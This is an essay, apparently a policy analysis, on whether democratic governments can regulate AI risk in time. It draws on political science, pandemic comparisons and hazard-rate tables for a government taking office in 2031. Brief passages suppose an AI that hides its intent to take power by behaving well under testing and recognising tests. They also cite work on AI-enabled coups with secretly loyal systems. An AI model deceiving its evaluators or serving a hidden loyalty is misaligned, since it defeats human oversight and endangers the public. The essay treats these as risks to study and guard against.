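Some elected governments have imposed costs on today's voters for the sake of later ones. Alan Jacobs, a political scientist, studied pension reforms in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States in *Governing for the Long Term* (2011). Canada raised pension contributions from about 6 per cent of covered earnings in 1997 to 9.9 per cent in 2003, to build a fund for people who would retire decades later. Jacobs concluded that governments make such investments when they feel safe from electoral defeat, expect the policy to bring large long-term benefits, and can overcome opposition from the groups that would bear the cost.

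Labour met the first of Jacobs's conditions in 2024, because it had a large majority and five years before it had to face voters. It was weaker on the other two, as ministers disagreed about how much an AI law would achieve and feared losing investment. Jacobs's account therefore fits the British delay better than fear of the next election does.

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis defines a veto player as a person or group whose agreement is necessary to change a policy. Adding a veto player can shrink but cannot enlarge the set of changes that all veto players prefer to the existing law. The set also shrinks as their views move further apart. A new veto player whose views lie between those of the others leaves the set unchanged.

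Tsebelis tested the theory in 1999 on labour laws in 15 West European countries between 1981 and 1991. Coalitions whose parties were further apart passed fewer significant laws. He also found that governments passed more significant laws when their views differed more from their predecessors'. An election that changes the government can therefore speed up legislation, because the new ministers disagree with more of the laws they inherit.

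The theory explains much of the American record. Trump could revoke an order alone, but a federal AI law needs the support of the House, 60 senators and the president. It also explains why the Montreal Protocol's members could tighten limits quickly once a two-thirds vote could bind them all. It does not explain Britain, where a government with a large Commons majority faced few veto players and still produced no law. Having few veto players lets a government act quickly only if it wants to act.

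Lobbying can change a government's position without an election. In late 2023 France opposed EU rules for general-purpose models, reversing the position it had taken about 18 months earlier under the same president. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) links the reversal to the rise of Mistral, whose co-founder Cédric O had been President Macron's minister for digital affairs. Kraus thinks Trump's election was a major reason for the wider retreat from AI safety in 2025, but France changed its position a year before that election.

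Ignorance is another possible cause of slow government. Rusbridger, in *Politicians have got no hope when it comes to AI*, recalls that few MPs understood the financial derivatives behind the 2008 crash or the mass surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. He asked ChatGPT how many of Britain's 650 MPs had the expertise to question AI companies, and it named one. That is a weak way to measure expertise, but his general point is reasonable. But unelected bank boards and regulators did not understand the derivatives either.

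### China's rules and the record of autocracies

If elections were the main cause of delay, governments without competitive elections should be much faster. China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023. It issued the final version with six other agencies in July, and the rules took effect on 15 August, 126 days after the draft. The EU was still negotiating its AI Act then.

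Comparing China with the EU exaggerates China's advantage, because the Chinese regulator was filling in details under existing laws on cybersecurity and data. Biden's reporting order, which also relied on an existing law, took effect about five months after the Chinese rules. China has been slower with a full statute. Its State Council put an AI law in its 2023 legislative plan, but the 2025 plan no longer included one.

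The Chinese rules also had a different purpose. They require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and to get security assessments for services that could influence public opinion. The final version exempted research and any system that a company doesn't offer to the public. China moved quickly to control chatbot output, but it left a gap similar to Europe's for internal use, where some of the worst AI risks could develop.

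Studies of the pandemic disagree about whether democracy slows a government down. Sebhatu and colleagues (2020) found that, among the mostly rich and democratic members of the OECD, countries with stronger democratic institutions took longer to impose restrictions and were more likely to copy their neighbours. Narita and Sudo, in *Curse of Democracy*, used a worldwide sample and found that democracies suffered more deaths and larger economic losses in 2020. They attributed this to weaker and narrower measures at the start of the outbreak, not to slower ones.

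The first result comes mainly from comparing democracies with one another, so it reveals little about dictatorships. The second depends on official death figures, and Mudit Kapoor, Anup Malani and colleagues (2020) found statistical signs that authoritarian governments had manipulated theirs. Frey, Chen and Presidente (2020) avoided this problem by using data on people's movements. Autocracies imposed stricter lockdowns, but under equally strict rules people in democracies reduced their travel by about 20 per cent more. A rule may therefore have more effect in a democracy once it is made, perhaps because more people accept it.

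### What a slower government may gain

A free press can help a government learn of a danger sooner. The economist Amartya Sen argued that no functioning democracy with a free press has suffered a major famine. In China, which had no free press, tens of millions of people died in the famine of 1959 to 1961 while local officials reported good harvests. Besley and Burgess (2002) found that Indian politicians responded more strongly to crises in places with more active media. In Wuhan, the police punished a doctor for a warning that a free press might have published.

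Opposition also makes it easier to abandon a mistake. Enow notes that faults in China's Covid-tracking apps trapped millions of people in lockdowns because they had no effective way to challenge the results. China kept its zero-Covid policy for almost three years, then dropped it abruptly in December 2022 after street protests. Many old people still hadn't had booster doses. Hong Xiao and colleagues (2023) estimated that 1.87 million more people than usual died in the next two months.

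These advantages matter less if the first mistake cannot be corrected. A free press helped correct British policy after March 2020, when the worst outcomes were still avoidable, but it would be no help after an AI takeover. Against AI risk, the press is therefore mainly useful for exposing smaller failures early, such as the break-ins of 2026, and that depends on companies disclosing them or employees speaking up.

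### Policy windows and the chance of a usable warning

Most proposals for new laws wait for years and then pass quickly or not at all. John Kingdon explained why in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on 247 interviews about American health and transport policy. He described three streams that usually develop separately: problems that people have noticed, solutions that experts have prepared, and politics, meaning the public mood and who holds power. A policy window opens when an event brings the streams together, and it soon closes when attention shifts or the people in office change.

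Elections create some of these opportunities to legislate on a predictable schedule. The day before the November 2026 midterms, Lorica (2026) expected in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* that Democratic gains would lead to more serious consideration of the existing proposals. An opportunity can also pass without a law. The G7 countries agreed a code of conduct on AI risks in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, but Kraus notes that their 2025 statement on AI did not contain the word "safety".

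Accidents open other windows. A warning is usable only if it comes early enough. If W, the date of the warning, replaces the date of taking office in the earlier test, the government is in time if

W + L < P

On the ordinary British timetable, a government needs between 13 and 38 months' warning before the point of no return. If a suitable law is already in force, a few weeks might be enough.

The break-ins of 2026 show that dangers from AI can come with warnings. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) said that failures to contain AI agents had moved "from theoretical to urgent in a matter of weeks". Governments had begun to respond before the July break-in. Germany's National Security Council, for example, decided on 8 June to set up an AI security institute.

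Governments are less certain to hear of the next incident. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes a June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal, and OpenAI has not said whether it reported the breach to the EU's AI Office. The duty to report depends on how lawyers read one definition in the Act, and a company may have a commercial reason to read that definition narrowly.

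How much warning governments get also depends on the kind of danger. Hackers and careless AI agents will probably cause many small incidents before a large one. A biological attack might come with no smaller attack before it. An AI that wanted to take power would have a reason to behave well until it could succeed, and models already recognise some tests. Governments can therefore expect warnings about misuse and poor containment, but should not rely on a warning about deliberate deception. Repeated incidents that do little harm could also make officials complacent.

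### Devices that outlast a term of office

A government can make it harder for its successors to neglect a risk, although no British parliament can stop a later one from repealing its laws. The best-known attempt, the Climate Change Act of 2008, requires ministers to set five-year limits on emissions about twelve years ahead. An independent committee advises on the limits and reports on progress. The Commons passed the Act by 463 votes to 3.

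Britain met its first three carbon budgets, which ran from 2008 to 2022 under six prime ministers, though the recession after the financial crisis made the early ones easier to meet. The High Court ruled in 2022 and again in 2024 that the government's plans for meeting later budgets were unlawful, so the legal duty had some force. But the Climate Change Act lasted largely because the main parties agreed with it, and in October 2025 the Conservatives promised to repeal it. A similar law for AI would also need something as easy to count as tonnes of carbon dioxide. The computing power used for frontier research might work, but it measures risk much less directly.

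Independent agencies take decisions away from politicians who face an election. Labour gave the Bank of England control of interest rates five days after winning the 1997 election, and formalised this in law the following year. Alesina and Summers (1993) compared 16 rich countries and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no worse growth. Countries that care more about keeping inflation low may also be more likely to make their central banks independent, so independence may not explain all of the difference in inflation.

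An agency's independence lasts only while politicians respect it. Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission in March 2025, although the law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. AI regulators would also face pressure from industry. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) said the White House might accept the industry's idea of a self-regulatory body, which AI companies would presumably fund themselves. Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, raises a similar problem with private verification organisations. AI companies would pay their own inspectors, much as banks paid the agencies that rated their bonds before 2008.

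Delegated powers with an expiry date, or sunset clause, let a government act quickly without making the power permanent. These clauses have failed both by letting powers last too long and by ending useful laws. Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act within about a week of the Birmingham pub bombings in 1974, and governments kept renewing its powers until a permanent law replaced them in 2001. The American ban on assault weapons, passed in 1994, lapsed after ten years because Congress did not renew it. The UK's Coronavirus Act is a better example, since most of its temporary powers expired on time. An AI law could let its detailed rules expire but keep the regulator and its right to inspect, so that the country would still have some protection if parliament were deadlocked.

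Commissioners for future generations have the weakest record. Israel's parliament created the post in 2001 and did not fill it again when the first commissioner's term ended in 2006. Hungary created a similar office in 2008 and merged it into the general ombudsman's office after about four years. Wales created its commissioner through a 2015 law, and the office still exists. The commissioner can review public bodies and make recommendations but cannot overrule anyone. The first Welsh commissioner opposed a new motorway near Newport, which the Welsh government cancelled in 2019. The first minister also cited its cost, so the commissioner's influence is hard to judge. A similar office might draw attention to AI risk but could not stop a training run.

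### The case for waiting

Some people think governments are right to be slow. Dean Ball, the main drafter of Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan, told Wiblin in September 2025 that democratic government "is sort of meant to be reactive". He put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90 per cent. But he argued that nobody yet knows what form it will take, and that people who impose their predictions on millions of others need more certainty than people who bet on them.

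Ball worries mainly about path dependency, in which early choices limit later ones. Rules written to stop rogue AI might weaken open-source developers and so concentrate power in a few companies, which he considers a more likely danger than rogue AI. Professions that want to protect their jobs might also gain influence over a central regulator. He makes exceptions for well-understood threats, such as attacks on encryption and the misuse of synthetic DNA, and for transparency and whistleblower protection, which would help in almost any future. He therefore opposed California's SB 1047 but supported SB 53.

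The computing thresholds in Biden's order and the EU's AI Act have become outdated, which supports Ball's argument. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) proposed regulating large developers instead of particular models. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, which both came after Biden's order, consider a company's size as well as its computing power. Legislators who waited two years therefore had a better design to copy. Lorica adds that a ban on self-improving AI would be hard to enforce without a clear definition, because engineers already use coding agents to improve training software.

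This advice from American sceptics of regulation has also appeared in China's state press. An article in China Daily (2026) argued that it would be premature to write regulations in response to Anthropic's Mythos models, and that governments should wait and monitor while the industry develops its own standards.

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, accept much of this but reject the conclusion that governments can wait. They agree that early rules often fail, and cite a 1992 American law on home taping that personal computers soon made obsolete. But hiring experts, setting up secure testing and writing flexible legal powers take years. A government that starts this work only when the danger is obvious will probably miss its chance to respond proportionately. They would therefore avoid heavy regulation for now and spend almost without limit on the ability to regulate later.

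McGuire replies that delay is politically risky. The longer governments put off a decision, the more public pressure builds and the more likely they are to respond hastily to a crisis. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) compare the result to software full of quick fixes. They argue that each time officials stretch a law written for another industry, they add to a "regulatory debt" that makes the next problem harder to solve. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create a new expert agency.

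The events of June 2026 illustrate what McGuire fears. On 2 June, Trump signed an order on voluntary testing that, according to its official fact sheet, created no mandatory licensing (The Blaze's *Is China so scary that we must hand over AI* (2026)). Within weeks the government had forced Fable 5 offline, and OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies, apparently at the government's request. Ball complained in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that this amounted to licensing in practice, and that nobody, including the officials in charge, knew the requirements.

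Ball blames the officials, but his complaint is also evidence against waiting. Congress had not passed a law defining when a model was too dangerous to release, so the executive improvised with export controls. A short law with published standards and a right of appeal would have restrained the government as well as the companies.

In June 2026, as he prepared to join OpenAI, Ball expected companies to make more of their most important decisions before any public release, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. A government cannot react to decisions it has no way of seeing. Waiting is therefore much easier to defend for rules about how people use AI, where Sayash Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect the effects to arrive slowly, than for the power to inspect what developers do with their own models.

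## Would a government formed in December 2031 be in time?

If the chance of passing the point of no return on AI is 10 per cent a year, a government that takes office in December 2031 and needs two years to act has a 48 per cent chance of being in time. Nobody knows the true annual figure, so the numbers below are illustrations, not forecasts. They are mainly useful for showing which changes would help most.

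### With the same risk every year

Let h be the annual hazard of passing the point of no return. The chance of getting safely through one year is 1 − h. If h stays the same, the chance of getting through the wait for a new government (w years) and then its response lag (L years) is

(1 − h)^(w + L)

The wait from December 2026 to December 2031 is five years. A two-year lag is near the middle of the usual British range of 13 to 38 months.

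| Annual hazard | Government acts now, 2-year lag | Takes office January 2029, 2-year lag | Takes office December 2031, 2-year lag | Takes office December 2031, 6-month lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 90% | 81% | 70% | 75% |
| 10% | 81% | 65% | 48% | 56% |
| 20% | 64% | 40% | 21% | 29% |

At a hazard of 10 per cent a year, cutting the lag from two years to six months raises the chance of acting in time from 48 to 56 per cent. Even a government that could act instantly would have only a 59 per cent chance, because most of the risk comes from the five-year wait. A government that started now, with the same two-year lag, would have an 81 per cent chance.

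Halving the hazard to 5 per cent raises the 2031 government's chance of being in time to 70 per cent, which is higher than it could reach by working faster. Its chance therefore depends more on what governments and companies do before it takes office than on how quickly it works afterwards.

### With a risk that rises and falls

A constant hazard is unrealistic, because most forecasters expect the danger to depend on how capable AI is. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the scenario behind Plan A, superintelligence arrives in 2030 unless the United States and China take decisive action. The hazard might rise as AI takes over AI research, then fall once people have either learned to control it or failed to. If progress is slower, the hazard might still be rising in 2033. The table gives one version of each path.

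| Year ending in December | Early peak | Slow rise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 10% | 2% |
| 2028 | 20% | 3% |
| 2029 | 25% | 4% |
| 2030 | 15% | 5% |
| 2031 | 10% | 6% |
| 2032 | 5% | 7% |
| 2033 | 5% | 8% |
| **Chance of being in time** | | |
| Acts now, 2-year lag | 72% | 95% |
| Takes office December 2031, 2-year lag | 37% | 70% |
| Takes office December 2031, 6-month lag | 40% | 79% |

The early peak gives a 46 per cent chance of passing the point of no return within three years. That is close to Christiano's estimate, reported by EconoTimes in November 2026, of a roughly 50 per cent risk of an AI takeover within three years if AI companies take no proactive steps. The slow rise gives a 19 per cent chance before December 2031, about the same as the 2023 survey of AI researchers implied for machines outperforming humans at every task by then. Neither forecast was about the point of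 no return, which could come before such machines exist, or never come if people can control them.

A shorter lag adds only three percentage points on the first path, compared with nine on the second, because most of the danger on the first path has either happened or been avoided by 2031. Preparing a 2031 government to act quickly is therefore useful mainly if AI progress is slower.

Someone who thought the two paths equally likely would give the 2031 government, with its two-year lag, a slightly better than even chance of finishing in time. If the world reached December 2031 without passing the point of no return, that chance would rise to 87 per cent. Ministers might not be able to tell whether the point had passed, but they would lose little by assuming that it had not, since their effort matters only in that case.

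### Dangers that recur every year

Being late means something different for pandemics and nuclear war than for AI. Suppose a severe pandemic has a 2 per cent chance of starting in any year, and that better preparation would halve that chance after a two-year lag. The chance of at least one in the next 30 years is 45 per cent if nothing changes, 28 per cent if a government starts work now, and 31 per cent if it starts in December 2031. The later start still provides about four fifths of the benefit of starting now, but it cannot help people who die in a pandemic before 2034.

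The same arithmetic applies to nuclear war, as long as the government can reduce the annual risk. New limits on warheads or better hotlines would still be worth having in 2034, though they would have been worth more in 2029.

AI poses both one-time and recurring dangers. Losing control of a superintelligence would happen once, so a rule made afterwards would be useless. Criminals can use AI to attack hospitals repeatedly, so even a late government could reduce the number of attacks. AI could also raise the annual risk of a pandemic by helping people make pathogens, which would make a delay in pandemic preparation more harmful than calculated above.

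### What a late government could still do about AI

An American president could start by using existing law. Three of the Defense Production Act's seven original parts remain in force, and according to LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, the executive could use them to regulate AI hardware and the creation and spread of models. On AI, Biden used the Act only to demand information.

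The Fable 5 order of June 2026 showed that such powers can work fast but badly. Like Ball, the Center for American Progress regards the government's control over releases as licensing in practice, and objects that Congress never explicitly authorised this. When officials partly restored access to Anthropic's Mythos on 26 June, their letter cited "significant progress" on certain risks. The Al Habtoor Research Centre points out that the letter did not specify the risks or what had changed. A president in a hurry would be tempted to copy this method, and could use it to punish critics.

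British ministers have weaker tools. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets them make emergency regulations without a prior vote when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. The emergency must have begun or be about to begin, so the Act would suit an AI attack on the electricity network better than a worrying result from an AI safety test.

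A new government could also take office with its laws already drafted. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, Whittlestone recommends writing blueprints for regulation that is politically impossible today, so that they are ready when interest returns. Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, published a similar blueprint four months before his congressional primary. His eight-point federal plan would have applied the Act's original reporting and testing requirements nationwide (Transformer, *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem*). Bores lost, but other politicians can still use the plan.

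In Britain, a finished draft bill could save much of the 6 to 12 months that departments normally spend on policy, consultation and drafting. It would need regular updating, because one written in 2028 could be as out of date by 2031 as the EU's computing threshold was by 2026.

Defences are useful even if the government can no longer stop dangerous models from spreading. Whittlestone suggests using AI to develop vaccines against engineered pathogens, building up governments' ability to monitor AI, and preparing for attacks on essential services. She expects these measures to appeal to politicians who care more about growth or national security than about AI safety, so a government could begin them well before 2031.

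A government formed in December 2031 could also join an international agreement, if one exists. Countries can accept or extend an agreement much faster than they can negotiate one. Biden, for example, extended New START two weeks after taking office. If the United States and China had not reached an agreement by December 2031, the new government would form about a year after superintelligence arrived, based on the dates in *AI 2040*.

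### The condition of government in 2031

All these options depend on the government of 2031 working about as well as today's. Manthorpe doubts this in *Westminster is asking the wrong question about AI*, and expects AI to make governing harder. Many public services cope only because claims, appeals and complaints take effort to file. If an AI agent can write a planning objection or a tribunal claim in seconds, offices that now manage could soon have more cases than they can handle. Serious cybercrime already costs Britain about £14.7 billion a year, or 0.5 per cent of GDP, by an estimate from before AI had much effect on it. A cabinet dealing with both problems would have less time for a frontier AI law.

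Even a successful slowdown could strain the government's finances. In the Plan A scenario, only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), an interview with Kokotajlo. The US government gets most of its revenue from taxes on incomes and wages, so it would have to find another source within a few years. The economy in the scenario grows extremely fast, so there would be plenty to tax, but Congress would have to agree on how to tax it.

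#### Company power and elections

AI companies already influence the rules that apply to them. On 21 May 2026, Trump postponed an order on voluntary testing while executives were on their way to the signing ceremony (Fortune, 2026). He said he did not want anything to get in the way of America's lead over China. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that a few last-minute calls stopped the signing even though the order disclaimed any mandatory authority. The draft would have let companies submit models up to 90 days before release, but the order Trump signed less than two weeks later reduced this to 30 days.

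Money has had a weaker effect on elections so far. Political groups funded by the AI industry spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in 2026, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation, while Public First, which Anthropic supports, wants stronger safeguards. Most of the Republicans either side backed in close races lost. Public First spent about $15 million on Bores, who lost to another candidate who campaigned on AI safety.

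The industry did better in California, where at least nine Democrats backed by technology companies won seats in the legislature (Wolffe, 2026, *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races*). Spending may have more effect in contests that few voters follow. Those contests matter because the states have gone further than Congress on AI.

By 2031 AI companies could be far richer and their products more persuasive. *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026) describes a study of chatbot conversations with nearly 80,000 British people. The study found that the models were very persuasive, were becoming more so and sometimes made up facts. A company or government that controlled a popular chatbot could try to influence an election through its conversations with voters. The study does not show that this would succeed, since voters also hear from friends, newspapers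 and rival chatbots.

In the most extreme case, voters could no longer remove the government. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that a small group could seize power even in an established democracy if AI replaced the soldiers and officials whose support the group would otherwise need. Leaders of AI projects could also build systems that are secretly loyal to them. Such a coup would be a point of no return for democracy even if people never lost control of AI. This risk is also a reason to be careful with emergency powers, because a future president could use a law against dangerous AI to take over AI companies.

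#### Whether AI could speed up government

Governments already use AI in some of their central work. Dunn reports that a British Act of Parliament contains text written by a language model, and that officials used AI to analyse departments' funding bids in the 2025 Spending Review. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier on Security, 2025) reports that a US federal programme rewards companies for using AI to quickly reject requests for treatment deemed wasteful. This saves time, but a wrong refusal could harm a patient's health.

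AI could considerably shorten the time it takes to prepare a law. It can summarise consultation responses, compare a draft with existing Acts and write a first version of the guidance. If it halved the time spent on preparation and guidance, the ordinary British total would fall from 13–38 months to about 9–29. Parliament would take up most of the remaining time, and MPs and peers need some of it to decide whether they agree.

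Simon Case, formerly Britain's most senior civil servant, asked Dunn why anyone would resist a technology that could save so much time. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, answered that "writing is thinking". She wants legislators to choose each word with great care because a court case decades later might depend on one. Her objection is stronger for drafting the law than for sorting thousands of consultation responses. A department that used an American company's model to draft AI regulation would also be relying on a supplier that the law was meant to restrain.

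Faster drafting would not have saved Britain's AI bill, which ministers never put out to consultation. Companies and campaigners can also use AI to write objections and legal challenges, which would take up some of the time gained by drafting faster.

Governments can also lose expertise. Dominic Cummings, once Boris Johnson's chief adviser, told City Journal that Keir Starmer approved closing Downing Street's data science and AI team on his first day in office. Cummings set up the team and is not a neutral source, but a 2031 government could lose valuable staff in the same way.

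### Persuading politicians or replacing them

Some people who want stronger AI rules would press the politicians already in office, while others would rather elect new ones.

Kuperman (2025), in *The case for a pro-AI safety political party in the US*, proposes founding a centrist party that would spend 10 to 25 per cent of its time on AI. Kuperman argues that the party would not need to win, citing Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who averaged about 5 per cent in the polls in 2024, endorsed Trump and became health secretary. Kuperman estimates from presidential campaign spending since 2004 that winning 5 per cent of the vote would cost about $90 million at worst, or about $20 million if the party were as efficient as the Green candidate in 2024.

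The estimate assumes that each extra percentage point costs the same, but a party's first supporters are usually the easiest to win. The cheapest campaign in the data, the Libertarian one of 2024, won less than half a per cent of the vote, so it is poor evidence for Kuperman's suggestion that a party could win 10 per cent with $12 million.

Other readers objected that if enough voters cared about AI to support a new party, the existing parties would adopt the issue. A commenter on *The case for an AI safety political party in the US* feared that AI would become as partisan as the environment, with one party opposing whatever the other supported. Third parties in American elections can also hurt their own cause by taking votes from the more sympathetic of the two main candidates. Kuperman acknowledges this danger and suggests that the party could endorse that candidate in closely contested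 states.

Running candidates within the main parties avoids some of these problems but takes a long time. *US electoral politics* recommends that first-time candidates run for state legislatures, because few people compete for the seats and winners can go on to higher office. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's two main AI safety bills, is an encouraging example. He won Nancy Pelosi's old seat in Congress in November 2026, according to *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race* (Torrez and Seldon, 2026). But he had entered the state senate ten years earlier, and someone who entered a state legislature in 2028 and took as long would reach Congress in 2038.

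Candidates who skip the lower offices often lose. Carrick Flynn, a researcher backed by many effective altruists, ran for Congress in Oregon in 2022 and lost despite ample funding. Kaufman (2026), in *Coming around to political donations*, concluded from this that donors should check early whether a candidate appeals to voters, for example by asking whether they have won a local election. *EA shouldn't try to exercise direct political power* argues against effective altruists seeking office at all, because those who won would nearly all be Democrats and would lose potential Republican allies.

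The 2028 presidential election offers a quicker route. In *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes*, Herd (2026) expects most candidates to sound cautious about AI by the general election, so voters would have to identify the sincere ones in the primaries. A president who took the danger seriously could slow development without waiting for Congress. A commenter replied that AI is barely among voters' main concerns and would decide few primary votes. Herd conceded that the plan depends on the issue becoming more prominent.

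Humans in Control, a campaign group founded in January 2026, is already training volunteers in states that vote early in the primaries. It wants the next president to take executive action in early 2029, but acknowledges that grassroots pressure alone won't be enough.

Campaigners in Britain have concentrated on sitting politicians. *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026) reports that ControlAI briefed more than 150 lawmakers in little over a year and that 112 backed its campaign for binding rules. But ministers control most of Parliament's time, and by December they had not promised an AI bill. The campaign's message may also work better on politicians than on voters. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a survey in five countries in which public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years.

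Kuperman thinks persuading politicians fails without the threat of losing an election. *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) gives the example of marijuana, which was still illegal under federal law although most Americans had wanted to legalise it since 2013. A reader replied, using invented odds, that a 10 per cent chance of persuading a likely president is better than a 1 per cent chance of electing an ideal one. Kuperman answered that people can try both, and that politicians will not listen until voters care.

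If the hazard is 10 per cent a year, a government that starts in December 2031 must be 1.7 times as likely to act as today's government to be equally valuable, assuming both have the same lag. At 20 per cent, it must be three times as likely. A president who takes office in January 2029 needs to be only 1.25 times as likely at the lower hazard and 1.6 times at the higher one. It is easy to imagine a president that much more willing than Trump to restrain AI companies, so the 2028 election looks like a better target than a new party. In Britain, where the prime minister already accepts that AI could cause significant harm, pressing the current government seems better than waiting for the next.

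### When "too late" makes itself true

The belief that a later government could not help can be self-fulfilling. If campaigners and officials give up on 2031, nobody will draft the bills or train the inspectors, and a government that could have acted in six months will need two years. At a hazard of 10 per cent a year, that delay alone lowers the chance of acting in time by eight percentage points. Giving up could also bring the point of no return closer, because that date depends on how much influence people still have.

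Herd compares today's despair about government to the expectation in January 2020 that governments would do nothing about Covid. Two months later they were closing schools and borders. The comparison fairly shows how quickly politicians can change their minds, though for many people those measures came too late. Kuperman argues more modestly that forecasts are uncertain enough to make the attempt worthwhile, even if it is probably too late.

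Optimism about a government formed in 2031 won't help if the deadline for acting has already passed, and planning for 2031 could become an excuse to do less in 2027. But preparing for a future government overlaps with work that is useful now. A bill drafted for a future government can also go to the present one, and volunteers who learn to campaign in local elections will be more useful in a presidential one. Richardson (2025), in *2028 should not be AI safety's first foray into politics*, argued for starting early so that the first major test of political support is not "the one time it has to work".
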